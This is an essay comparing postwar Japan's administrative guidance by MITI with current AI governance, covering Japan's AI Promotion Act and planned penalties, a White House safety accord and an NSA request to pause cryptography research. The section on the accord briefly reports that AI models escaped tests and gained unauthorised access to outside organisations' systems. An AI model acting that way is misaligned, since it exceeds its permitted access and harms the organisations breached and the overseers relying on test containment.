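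Frontier AI developers raise money from shareholders, technology companies and investment funds in many countries. The US government can block some foreign investments on security grounds, but it does not decide which developers get capital. It also could not easily compete with these investors, because a subsidised loan large enough to interest a leading developer would cost many times the US testing centre's budget.

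Japanese companies also sold mainly to Japanese customers, from factories they could not move, so MITI's goodwill was valuable to them for as long as they existed. Other kinds of business could move more easily, even within Japan. A builder who disliked one city's demands for school contributions, for example, could put up his next apartment block in another.

An AI developer sells its models around the world from the start, but it would struggle to leave the United States. Its engineers and many of its data centres are there, and Washington controls exports of the chips it would need elsewhere. So this condition partly holds for the American government but hardly for Britain's, because a developer could withhold a new model from Britain and lose only a small part of its revenue.

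### Courts that companies seldom used

Suing was slow and expensive in Japan, largely because the government kept the legal profession small. *Sheathing the Sword of Justice in Japan* (Haley, 1982) reports that fewer than 500 people a year could enter the profession, including future judges and prosecutors. Japan had about one judge for every 60,000 people, down from one for every 22,000 in 1890. West Germany had one for every 4,000. Each Japanese judge decided nearly twice as many cases as a judge in California.

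The law also kept many disputes about officials out of court. Judges usually would not hear a complaint about a mere request from an official, as the merchants fighting the Iwate shopping centre found. Consumers and other groups often had no right to sue.

Miwa and Ramseyer object that a company could get around this by ignoring the request. Officials would then have to give up or take a formal step, such as refusing a permit, which the company could challenge. They also point out that by the late 1980s, builders all over Japan were suing cities over guidance, and often winning. Ginsburg nevertheless describes court oversight as minimal. By one count he cites, courts reversed the government in only 1.8 per cent of administrative cases in 1975 and 4.4 per cent in 1990. By another count, about 9 per cent of suits against the national government and 11 per cent of those against local governments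 succeeded between 1986 and 1995.

Low success rates do not prove that judges favoured officials, because companies may have brought weak cases and officials may have settled the strong ones. The two views are also compatible. A determined company had a fair chance of stopping illegal pressure, but most of those that tried were builders in disputes with city governments. Few manufacturers challenged MITI in court, and a ministry that expects no lawsuit can make bolder requests.

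American officials have to expect one, as the Anthropic dispute showed.

### Law with weak sanctions

Haley thought weak courts hurt Japanese officials as much as they protected them. He borrowed the legal scholar Kawashima Takeyoshi's comparison of Japanese law to an heirloom sword, to be treasured but not used. On this view, MITI made requests because it had few ways to give binding orders.

Before the war, Japanese officials could enforce their orders directly. Parliament repealed that power in 1947 without replacing it with anything effective. Japanese judges also lack the power of contempt, which lets an American judge fine or jail people until they obey a court order. German judges lack it too, but German law at the time let them punish people who defied an injunction with fines of up to 500,000 marks or up to two years' confinement.

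This left criminal prosecution, which prosecutors rarely used against companies. In more than thirty years they had brought six cases under the competition law, three of them in 1949. Haley also heard from a Tokyo lawyer about small firms whose trade associations surrounded their buildings to keep tax inspectors out. The lawyer suggested that the inspectors could do little about it.

Officials who could not compel companies had to bargain with them. Haley therefore described administrative guidance as a process of compromise "dictated by government weakness rather than strength". He made an exception for customs and immigration, where officials physically controlled the goods or people. This fits MITI's record, since its strongest powers were over imports and foreign technology. The exception is less encouraging for AI oversight because, although officials can stop chips at a port, a company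 can send a finished model abroad over the internet.

Haley thought that Japanese society filled the gap with sanctions of its own, such as the banks' refusal to deal with defaulters. In a series of lawsuits over a drug that had injured patients, the companies found it easier to agree on more than $100 million in damages than to make the public apology the plaintiffs demanded. But he noted that exclusion works only if people cannot easily join another group or manage alone. AI engineers change employers often, and their companies have customers and investors in many countries, so exclusion would probably be a weak threat.

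The weakness of Japanese sanctions also suggests that an American AI office could have an advantage over MITI. If Congress passed a statute giving the office power to issue orders, it could ask a judge to enforce them, and a company that defied the judge would face contempt. The office would then have less need to bargain with companies than MITI did.

The sociologist David Johnson (1993) argues in *Authority with Power*, a review of Haley's 1991 book on the same theme, that Haley exaggerates how little coercion matters in Japan and how much it matters elsewhere. The criticism seems fair for MITI, which did refuse permits. Still, Haley's account explains why the ministry so often settled for less than it had asked for, as it did with Sumitomo Metals.

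### Did Japanese culture make companies comply?

A simpler explanation is that Japanese companies defer to authority, but Miwa and Ramseyer call such stereotypes bizarre. The economists Kazushi Ohkawa and Henry Rosovsky wrote in the early 1970s that "no Japanese would dare ask" a MITI official for the legal basis of an instruction, only a few years after Sumitomo had questioned MITI's authority in front of the whole country. Paul Krugman later wrote of "habits of deference to central authority". Miwa and Ramseyer also say that the government could not direct the economy as it wanted even during the Second World War, when popular support was at its height.

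They assume, without proving it, that Japanese companies rarely follow an unprofitable instruction unless forced to, but the evidence from litigation supports them. In a 1978 article, Haley argued that the Japanese sued rarely because their government limited the supply of judges and lawyers, not because they disliked going to court. As David Johnson notes, Norway, Sweden and South Korea all had lower litigation rates than Japan, so rare lawsuits are hardly peculiar to Japan. The government has since changed its policy on lawyers, and about 1,500 people a year now pass the bar examination.

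Haley's 1991 book gives more weight to history and culture than to deliberate policy. Johnson thinks the two explanations overlap, because political choices shape a culture over time. Between the wars, for instance, Japanese leaders promoted conciliation for many kinds of dispute, partly to keep legal rights from displacing traditional morals. Some of what foreigners took for ancient custom may have resulted from this policy.

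COVID-19 provided a more recent test of deference to government. During the first state of emergency, in April and May 2020, prefectural governors asked bars, restaurants and entertainment venues to close or shorten their hours. Nearly all of them complied, although the law had no penalty for refusing. Deference may not fully explain this, because many customers were staying at home anyway and local governments paid businesses that cooperated.

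Compliance weakened as the restrictions continued. In February 2021 parliament let governors issue orders backed by fines of up to 300,000 yen, and governors in 17 prefectures used this power during the emergencies from April to September. In August 2021 the owner of a bar in Chiba, near Tokyo, reopened after little more than a week and served alcohol, saying that he would otherwise go bankrupt. Another bar in the prefecture had never stopped serving alcohol, and its manager had seen an official patrol once.

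Publicity did not always work either. An epidemiologist advising Tochigi Prefecture warned that naming businesses that stayed open would attract customers to them. The prefecture named them anyway, and by his account this did attract customers. An AI office that named a developer for releasing a dangerously capable model might also attract customers to it, since some buyers would read the warning as a recommendation.

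In July 2021 Nishimura Yasutoshi, the minister in charge of the pandemic response, proposed asking banks to pressure restaurants that ignored the rules, and asking alcohol suppliers to stop serving them. The next day he withdrew the plan to use the banks. He made these proposals because the government could not count on restaurants to defer to it.

Most businesses still complied, and some members of the public harassed those that did not, so social pressure had an effect. The refusals suggest that it had limits. Owners became more willing to defy a request when obeying it threatened their business. A request to delay its main product for a long time could threaten an AI developer's business in the same way.

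South Korea and Taiwan are the other standard examples of developmental states, and South Korean agencies also relied heavily on administrative guidance. Neither country shares Japan's culture, so the methods cannot depend on anything uniquely Japanese.

However, the comparison does not show whether informal direction would work in a democracy with a different legal tradition. Japan had ruled Korea and Taiwan as colonies and left its administrative institutions behind. South Korean statutes were still largely copies of Japanese ones until the 1980s. The three countries also shared a Confucian respect for officials chosen by examination. And for most of its high-growth years South Korea was a dictatorship, where a businessman who ignored a request risked more than losing a permit.

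Taken together, the evidence is against culture as the main reason Japanese companies obeyed MITI. Culture may have made them somewhat readier to agree, or at least to hide their disagreement. But they resisted when obeying would have cost them a lot, and their obedience usually had a more ordinary explanation.

### Why Japan and South Korea put limits on their officials

Japan passed its Administrative Procedure Act in 1993 and South Korea passed one in 1996. Ginsburg asks why two countries with such similar laws chose such different reforms. South Korea's law required ministries to publish many draft laws and regulations for comment. Separate reforms gave citizens a right to official information and several new ways to complain. A commission reviewed existing regulations, and by 2000 the government had abolished or amended 58 per cent of them. Japan's law had no provisions on public comment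 on new rules and did little to widen access to the courts.

His explanation starts from a problem every government has. Politicians must leave most decisions to officials, who know more than they do and may want different things. Politicians can choose loyal officials and control their promotions, or they can give the public procedural rights and let lawsuits reveal what officials are doing. The second method slows the government down, and their opponents can use it too.

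A party that expects to stay in power, as the LDP did, will prefer to supervise officials itself. A party that expects to lose will want strong procedures, because they will also bind the next government. South Korea's leaders were in this position when the country became democratic in 1987, because three rivals had roughly equal support, their parties were weak, and no president could serve twice. Presidents could no longer purge the bureaucracy as Chun Doo Hwan had done in 1980, when by some accounts he removed 18,000 officials.

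The theory fits South Korea better than Japan. The Japanese parliament passed its act in November 1993, when the LDP was briefly out of office and, according to the theory, the shaky coalition in power should have wanted strong procedures. Ginsburg also observes that the bureaucracy drafted the bill itself, which may explain more than the theory does. He credits political scandals, slower growth, American trade pressure and lobbying by the main business federation with helping the law pass. Japan did add a public comment procedure for regulations in 2005, when the LDP was back in power.

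If Ginsburg is broadly right, MITI's ability to largely avoid procedural requirements and lawsuits was linked to one party's long hold on power. Parties that regularly replace each other have good reason to create such requirements and give people the right to sue. An American AI office could not expect to keep MITI's freedom for long, because whichever party was out of power would want to restrict it.

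Procedures also protect the powerful. In 1999, South Korea's five largest business groups went to court to challenge penalties from the competition authority. Frontier developers could afford to go to court over every order they disliked.

### American limits on informal pressure

American officials also make informal requests, a practice sometimes called "jawboning". The First Amendment's protection of free speech is the main constitutional limit on this practice. In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a New York regulator who had allegedly used her power over insurance companies to hurt the gun-rights group.

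Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services. The National Rifle Association (NRA) offered its members insurance through companies she regulated, and her investigators found that some of the policies broke state law. According to the NRA, she met executives of the insurer Lloyd's in February 2018 and told them she would be less interested in the company's other violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed to scale back its business with the NRA. In April, she sent insurers and banks guidance letters encouraging them to review their relationships with such groups.

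The Court ruled unanimously for the NRA. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but they violate the First Amendment if their conduct "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" and they aim to punish or suppress speech. Judges look at the official's power, what the official said and how the company reacted. It made no difference that the insurance policies were illegal, or that Lloyd's could see the offer as a favour.

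The Court drew on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, its 1963 decision about a state commission that sent booksellers lists of objectionable publications. The commission could not punish anyone, but booksellers reasonably took its notices as threats. An AI office with no legal powers of its own could therefore still break the rule, for example by hinting at what another department might do.

The NRA won on the principle but got no damages from Vullo. The Supreme Court had assumed that the group's allegations were true, because no court had yet tried the facts. In July 2025 the federal appeals court in New York held that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier cases had made clear that their conduct was illegal. Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025) quotes the court's reason, a "markedly attenuated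 link" between enforcing the law against the insurers and infringing the NRA's speech. On 23 February 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. A company in the NRA's position may do better to ask a judge to stop the pressure than to sue the official for money.

The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes a fine line between convincing and coercing. The legal risk to an AI office also depends on what it requests. The rule in *Vullo* is about speech, so it would not have stopped MITI from threatening Sumitomo's coal supply to make it reduce steel output. A request to fix a security flaw seems similarly safe. The office would run a much greater risk if it pressed a developer to keep research findings secret, change a model's political answers or stop criticising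 the government, or if it asked a cloud provider to drop a developer because of the developer's opinions. A developer could argue that releasing a model is itself speech, and if judges accepted this, the rule would apply to much of what the office did.

In American law, "agency guidance" means general statements, not requests to particular companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* explains that agencies use these statements to interpret the law or announce policy, such as which violations they will pursue first. Because the statements do not bind companies, agencies can issue them without the public notice and comment that the US Administrative Procedure Act requires for binding rules.

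Some agencies are accused of using guidance to change the law without this procedure. The Congressional Research Service notes that when a company challenges a policy statement, the case often depends on whether the statement is really a binding rule. Suppose an AI office announced that it "encouraged" a certain safety test, then investigated every developer that skipped it. A court could well decide that the test was compulsory and strike down the policy. The office would then have to propose a rule, invite comments and answer them, which usually takes many months.

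Congress can also cancel some guidance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* (2018), the act can cover guidance documents as well as binding rules. Both houses must pass a joint resolution to reject one, and the president must sign it unless Congress overrides a veto. But the act exempts rules that apply only to particular parties, so a private request to one developer would probably escape both this check and the public comment procedure. American law thus gives officials some reason to deal with developers privately and one at a time, as MITI often did.

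### Which conditions a government could replace

A legislature cannot recreate the conditions of postwar Japan, and few people would want it to keep one party in office or make it harder to sue. It could still look for other ways to get some of the same benefits.

| Condition in Japan | Possible substitute | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| One party in power | Duties written into law, with several years' funding at once | Confidence that the next government will want the same things |
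| Agreement on growth | A short list of dangers that both parties want to prevent | Agreement on how much delay is acceptable |
| Long-serving officials | Protected technical posts with better pay | MITI's prestige, and protection from a president who ignores the rules |
| Bank loans and closed borders | Safety conditions on public contracts, chips or power | Influence over a developer that needs none of these |
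| Companies tied to the home market | Common rules among allied countries | Influence over developers elsewhere |
| Few lawsuits | Clear legal powers and quick appeals | Freedom to make requests without legal advice |

Long-serving officials look like the easiest condition to find a substitute for, because a country can hire experts and protect their jobs without changing its party system. Agreeing on common rules with allies would take much longer but would not require any country to change how it governs itself. How well the substitutes for cheap capital work would depend on how much a developer needs them, and the strongest companies would usually need them least.

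The stability that came from one-party rule is the hardest condition to reproduce. A statute with support from both parties would help, since a new president could not revoke it alone, the way Trump revoked Biden's order. But a president can also leave a statute unenforced. This uncertainty would most weaken an office that relied on requests, because a developer deciding whether to agree would have to guess who would be in charge when it was time for the government to return the favour.

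## Informal guidance for AI developers in Japan and the United States

Japan and the United States both steer AI developers mainly by request. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) compares the AI policies of seven countries and the European Union as of August 2026. According to the paper, Japan's AI law relies on guidance, information requests and public disclosure and has no penalties for companies, while the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. Japan has since started drafting penalties. The White House has instead obtained voluntary promises from six companies.

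### Japan's AI Promotion Act

The AI Promotion Act became law on 4 June 2025. It created an Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters under the cabinet, with the prime minister as its head, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy as deputies, and every other minister as a member. The Cabinet Office does the staff work. MITI had to compete with rival ministries for influence, whereas the headquarters includes all of them and the prime minister can settle their disputes.

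The English text of the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025) gives officials little formal power over companies. Article 16 directs the government to collect information about AI, analyse cases in which misuse of AI has infringed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice based on what it learns. Article 25 lets the headquarters request documents and explanations from ministries and other public bodies. The headquarters can also ask anyone else to cooperate if it finds this particularly necessary. No article lets officials compel a company to hand over a document or withdraw a model.

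Under Article 7, businesses using or supplying AI "must cooperate" with government measures. This is hard to reconcile with the Administrative Procedure Act's rule that guidance is voluntary. A developer that refused a request could cite that rule, and officials could cite Article 7. The developer's position would probably be weakest if officials wanted only information, because the Administrative Procedure Act's protections mostly do not cover requests for information.

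Officials may also be able to embarrass a company by publishing its name. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide by practising lawyers, interprets Article 16 as allowing this when a business violates its obligations. The article does not mention naming, so this interpretation presumably rests on its general wording about providing information and taking "other necessary measures". Publicity would hurt a developer that sells to cautious customers such as banks, but it might do less harm to one whose customers want the most capable model available.

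The Act is mostly about promoting AI. It commits the government to supporting research, sharing computing facilities and making Japan's AI industry more competitive. The Cabinet Office's July 2026 plan under the Act repeats the aim of becoming "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The officials who ask a developer to be careful are therefore also trying to attract its business, much as METI officials both regulated and promoted nuclear power.

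### The guideline and the government's purchasing rules

The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters adopted its main guidance for companies, the *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization*, on 19 December 2025. The guideline lists ten considerations, including safety, fairness, privacy and innovation, and deliberately sets no single standard for meeting them. Under the guideline, developers should manage risks throughout a model's life, explain its limits to users, assess whether criminals could use it for cyberattacks or fraud, and plan for system failures. A footnote recommends testing by outsiders as well as by the developer's own staff.

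Most of these requests are so general that a developer would struggle to tell whether it had complied. For example, if someone asks about training data that a developer considers a trade secret, the headquarters expects the developer to consider the request sincerely and discuss it. MITI, by contrast, told steelmakers how many tons to produce. The guideline also does not mention biological weapons, one of the dangers that most worry AI safety researchers.

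Japan's government sets more specific rules when it buys AI itself. Under a May 2025 procurement guideline, each ministry was to appoint a chief AI officer, and a 2026 guideline covers how ministries buy and use generative AI. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, report that ministries use check sheets to set testing requirements for suppliers. Ministries verify a system before release and again after a major update to its model. The guideline also provides for incident reports.

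A supplier that refuses loses the sale, so this gives the government leverage of the kind MITI had. How much leverage is hard to judge. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) describes a government AI service for 180,000 employees, which would be a good contract for most software companies but probably a small one for a leading AI developer. Under the same plan, ministries are to avoid depending too heavily on any one company or model. If they succeed, a threat to change supplier will be more credible.

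### The study of twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues' study is the best evidence so far on how Japan's approach compares with others. They looked at places that have no frontier developer of their own but matter as markets or rule-makers, including Japan, Britain, Brazil, Korea and Kenya, with the European Union as the twentieth. Five researchers read official texts in June and July 2026. They recorded every provision on four subjects:

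- assessing large-scale risks
- evaluating models and verifying claims about them
- banning uses or capabilities, and watching for breaches
- reporting serious incidents

For each provision, they noted who had to act and whether the text was binding. When they completed a search and found nothing, they recorded that too, so that a country with no rule on incident reports would not look like one they had failed to check.

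The study found 382 provisions in 101 documents, with 22 per cent of the provisions in binding law. The European Union and Brazil accounted for more than half of the binding provisions. Japan had 25 provisions in five documents, none of them binding, although it was one of only five jurisdictions with more than one provision on every subject.

Japan does have an AI law, the AI Promotion Act, but it did not meet the researchers' criteria. They counted a document only if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, or dealt with risks specific to it. The Act defines AI much more broadly and creates no duty aimed at the most capable models. The researchers also excluded defence, national security and judicial decisions.

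The most important finding for the MITI comparison came from an interview in which a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". The expert's example was the security screening of telecommunications suppliers, which officials issued as guidance without naming the company they had in mind, though everyone knew which it was. Schwab and colleagues conclude that a document's legal form is a poor predictor of how companies will behave.

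One interview is weak evidence. The researchers promised their interviewees anonymity, so readers cannot tell whether this one had been an official, a company lawyer or an academic. They held the interview to check their map of Japanese rules. Their method records what documents require, and they say they did not observe whether anyone complies. The telecommunications example also concerns suppliers whose customers were Japanese firms under close government supervision, so it tells us little about how a developer in San Francisco would respond to a request about its next model.

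Older evidence also suggests that "obey" is too strong. Sumitomo Metals and Idemitsu defied MITI, and some bars defied their governors during the pandemic. The interviewee may be right about what companies usually do when complying is a small burden or the request comes from an important customer, which would be consistent with most of MITI's record.

The study reports similar cases outside Japan. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has issued AI guidance that is not formally binding, but reviewers said that banks treat it as law because they could lose their licence for ignoring it. In Chile, an expert said that chatbots on commercial sites began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency recommended it, although industry had resisted at first. These cases also rest on the word of a few experts, but the Emirati case suggests that guidance is strongest when the agency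 issuing it already has some power over the company. This explanation is more useful than Japanese deference because other governments can act on it.

### Foreign developers and the Grok case

Nearly all the models that worry the Japanese government come from abroad. The headquarters' guideline applies to overseas businesses, according to one of its footnotes, but because it is voluntary, a foreign company may choose not to respond.

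In January 2026, people were using Grok, the AI model on Elon Musk's platform X, to make sexualised images from photographs of real people, and the images were spreading. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to make improvements immediately. On 16 January, the minister for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda, said that X had not responded, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). She said the government would consider every option, including legal measures, if nothing changed. The government had also asked X to report its plans and might issue guidance under the AI law, Bernama (2026) reported from Kyodo News.

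Late on the Wednesday before Onoda spoke, the developer, xAI, announced that it had stopped users from editing images of real people into revealing clothing, according to The Star's *Probe into Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). Japan was the latest of several countries to investigate, so its request may or may not have contributed to the change. But the episode does show that a company could leave the Cabinet Office without an answer while tens of millions of people in Japan reportedly used its service.

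Officials had stronger powers under a different law that July. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications found that five companies, including Google and X, had broken a duty to publish information under a law on online platforms. It issued formal recommendations and used a statutory power to collect reports from the companies, as it announced in *Recommendations, etc. Concerning Violations of the Publication Obligations* (2026). Once parliament had given officials a law to enforce, they could enforce it against foreign companies such as Google and X.

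### Japan's plan to add penalties

The Japanese government seems to have concluded that requests are no longer enough for the most capable models. In its July plan, the Cabinet Office promised to use Article 16 more quickly, to review the Act and to hire more technical staff for Japan's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models. One reason it gave was the risks of new frontier systems, including cyberattacks that AI agents could plan and carry out by themselves.

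On 18 November 2026, a government working group presented an outline for changing the Act. It would require companies, including those overseas, to take safety measures and report to the government if they supply high-performance AI that others could misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or nuclear terrorism. Penalties would apply only to companies that failed to report or disobeyed an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). A government panel outlined a bill on 27 November, as Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026) reports.

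The bill would keep much of the old style of administrative guidance. Officials could still begin with a conversation, and a developer that made an honest mistake about safety would not immediately face a penalty. But refusing to cooperate would have consequences, whereas X faced none when it failed to answer the Cabinet Office. The bill is not yet law, and parliament could weaken it. Even so, Japan, the country best known for administrative guidance, began planning a statutory backstop for AI less than eighteen months after passing a law without one.

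### The White House accord

The United States has moved towards making requests of AI developers. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, but the White House has since listed Musk's company as SpaceX.

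In the two-page document, the companies made four commitments about their frontier models:

1. They will run internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
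3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors will receive reports from all of these people and oversee the repairs.

Recent incidents prompted the wording about models breaking into systems. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar ones.

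Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six signatories, although both develop models and rent computing power to other developers. All six are American, so the accord does not bind the Chinese companies whose open models trail the leaders by only a few months. Those companies could not easily have signed a White House document, but their absence limits what the accord can do about dangers that spread through open models.

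The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. These meetings should be lawful as long as they discuss tests and security, but the president's signature would not protect them if they agreed to hold back products. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of fixing prices argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme. The US Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had specified how to obtain it. The Japanese oil executives of 1973 had a somewhat better defence than an American developer would have.

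### Missing a deadline

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the White House published one after its AI task force met with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out what each company has promised.

| Promise | Due |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
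| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards that the controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by the board's independent committee (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

The accord created no regulatory requirements, so a company faces no penalty for missing one of these dates. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The White House could criticize a late company in public or leave it out of later meetings. If a company falsely announced that it had hired an auditor, the Federal Trade Commission might treat that as deceiving customers, but it would have difficulty making the same case against a company that admitted it was late.

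A company can also meet every deadline without becoming much safer. It has to hire an auditor by New Year, but Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The promise about the board committee is only to "aim" for a meeting. Mascellino describes the auditor as reporting to that committee, so outsiders may never learn the findings.

The government does have ways to pressure companies that it has not mentioned, including the informal control over releases that Americans for Responsible Innovation has described. Two vice chairs of the task force have also worked close to other sources of government pressure. Andrew Ferguson became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, and Emil Michael was a senior Pentagon official during its dispute with Anthropic. The presence of such officials can put pressure on executives even if nobody threatens their company. MITI's requests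 often worked this way, but its officials had overseen the same industries for years, and companies knew roughly what would annoy them.

### How companies kept their 2023 promises

The White House has tried voluntary commitments before. In July 2023 seven companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, made eight promises to President Biden. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The promises included testing models before release, protecting model weights (the files of numbers needed to copy a model), and publishing what the models could and could not do.

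*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) broke each commitment into smaller criteria and scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over 50 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

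These scores don't distinguish between what a company does and what it discloses. A company may guard its weights well but score zero because it keeps the details from thieves. Another may publish an impressive policy that its engineers ignore. The study therefore shows that two years after a public promise to the president, outsiders could not confirm that most of the companies had kept an important part of it, but it can't show that eleven companies left their models unprotected.

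The study also doesn't show how much the promises changed companies' behavior. OpenAI was testing its models before 2023 and would presumably have continued. Johnson had the same difficulty separating MITI's effect from what would have happened anyway.

An outside auditor could close the gap that Wang and colleagues found by inspecting security measures that a company has good reason to keep secret. The public would need only a short statement of what the auditor checked and whether the company passed. The December timetable does not call for such a statement.

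### The request to pause cryptography research

The requests in the 2026 accord are easy for a large developer to meet, but a second American request was more demanding. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency reportedly wanted them to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptographic methods.

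They replied on 5 December with a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which announced no pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

This looks like the kind of partial compliance MITI often had to accept. The companies took several steps that would reduce the danger but did not publicly agree to the one that would have burdened them most. They may have agreed to more in private. Outsiders know about the request only from press reports, so they cannot compare what the agency wanted with what it got. In Japan, a company could normally insist on getting such a request in writing, although secrecy might well count as an exception.

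In Nakagawa's scheme this is Type C, or emergency, guidance. The case for asking before legislating is strong here, because banks and governments rely on the same cryptography, and drafting a law would take months and might tell attackers where to look. But the agency was asking private researchers to stop investigating a subject, which raises the free speech problem from the *Vullo* case if officials back the request with a threat. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objects on practical grounds in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

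The companies had also reported the weaknesses before anyone required them to. If an agency responds to such reports with demands, companies may report less. MITI could usually find out from a trade association how much steel a company was making, but the NSA may have no way to learn what a developer has discovered using an unreleased model unless the developer reports it.

### The two governments compared

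| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The Cabinet Office, and ministries as customers | The president and his task force, and separately the NSA |
| Lever behind the request | Government contracts, publicity, and a bill with penalties | None stated, but contracts, investigations and informal control over releases |
| What is public | The Act, the guideline and the national plan | The accord and its deadlines, but no official text of the NSA's request |
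| Who checks | The purchasing ministry, for what it buys, and a safety institute that cannot give orders | The company's own team, its board and an auditor it hires |
| What follows refusal | A lost sale, possibly publicity, and perhaps orders later | Nothing under the accord, though Anthropic's refusal of a contract term brought severe retaliation |

Japan's approach is easier to predict. A company can read the Act and the purchasing rules and estimate what it risks by refusing a request. In Washington, a developer might miss a deadline and hear nothing, or refuse a contract term and have the president tell every agency to stop using its products. That uncertainty may frighten some developers into agreeing, but it is a poor way to get a particular safety measure, because a developer that cannot tell which refusals will have consequences has no reason to put the important requests first.

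The United States can withhold far more than Japan can. Five of the six signatories develop leading models in the United States, and the sixth, Nvidia, designs the chips that most of them use. Under the compliance calculation set out earlier, Washington could threaten a much larger loss than Tokyo could, but it has not tied that loss to the promises in the accord.

Neither country has a strong independent evaluator. Schwab and colleagues found the same gap almost everywhere. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation in their study, 90 involved companies or agencies assessing themselves. None of the safety institutes they examined had enforcement powers, and the European AI Office was the only evaluation body that could act on its findings. The American accord at least calls for an outside review, although the company chooses the reviewer.

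### Whether voluntary agreements delay laws

Defenders of the accord can point to its speed. Its first deadlines fall about three months after the signing, while the three main American bills are still proposals. The six companies will also have to find auditors and decide what an audit should cover, and legislators could learn from the companies' mistakes before making audits compulsory. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to put the measures into law.

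Japan offers some support for this view. Its 2025 Act required the government to review how the law was working and take any measures the review showed to be necessary. The government did the review and now plans to add penalties. Having a weak law did not stop Japan from planning a stronger one, and it gave officials a headquarters and some experience to build on.

Critics can point to the promises companies made in 2023, which the companies said they intended to keep until regulations on the same subjects came into force. A little over three months later, in October, Biden turned some of these promises into duties by executive order. But Trump revoked the order, and more than three years after the first promises, Congress has passed no law to replace them. Each new agreement allows politicians who oppose regulation to say that the companies are already dealing with the problem. Trump came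 close to making this argument when he said the firms should police themselves.

The twenty-jurisdiction study shows how long a government can remain at this stage. Britain, Canada, Japan and others have built institutes and published tests while putting off any requirement that developers take them. An expert told the researchers that Canada's voluntary code carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it. Brazil's general AI bill has been before its legislature for more than three years. This does not prove that voluntary measures caused the delay, since a government reluctant to legislate will tend to choose them anyway.

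The accord seems worth having, because the alternative in September was probably no agreement. But it lacks the review clause that helped Japan move on from its earlier guidance, and Congress could not learn from the timetable whether the companies' controls work. The administration could fix much of this without a new law by asking each company to publish its auditor's name, what the auditor examined and when the audit will finish. If a developer refused, Congress would have a good reason to legislate.
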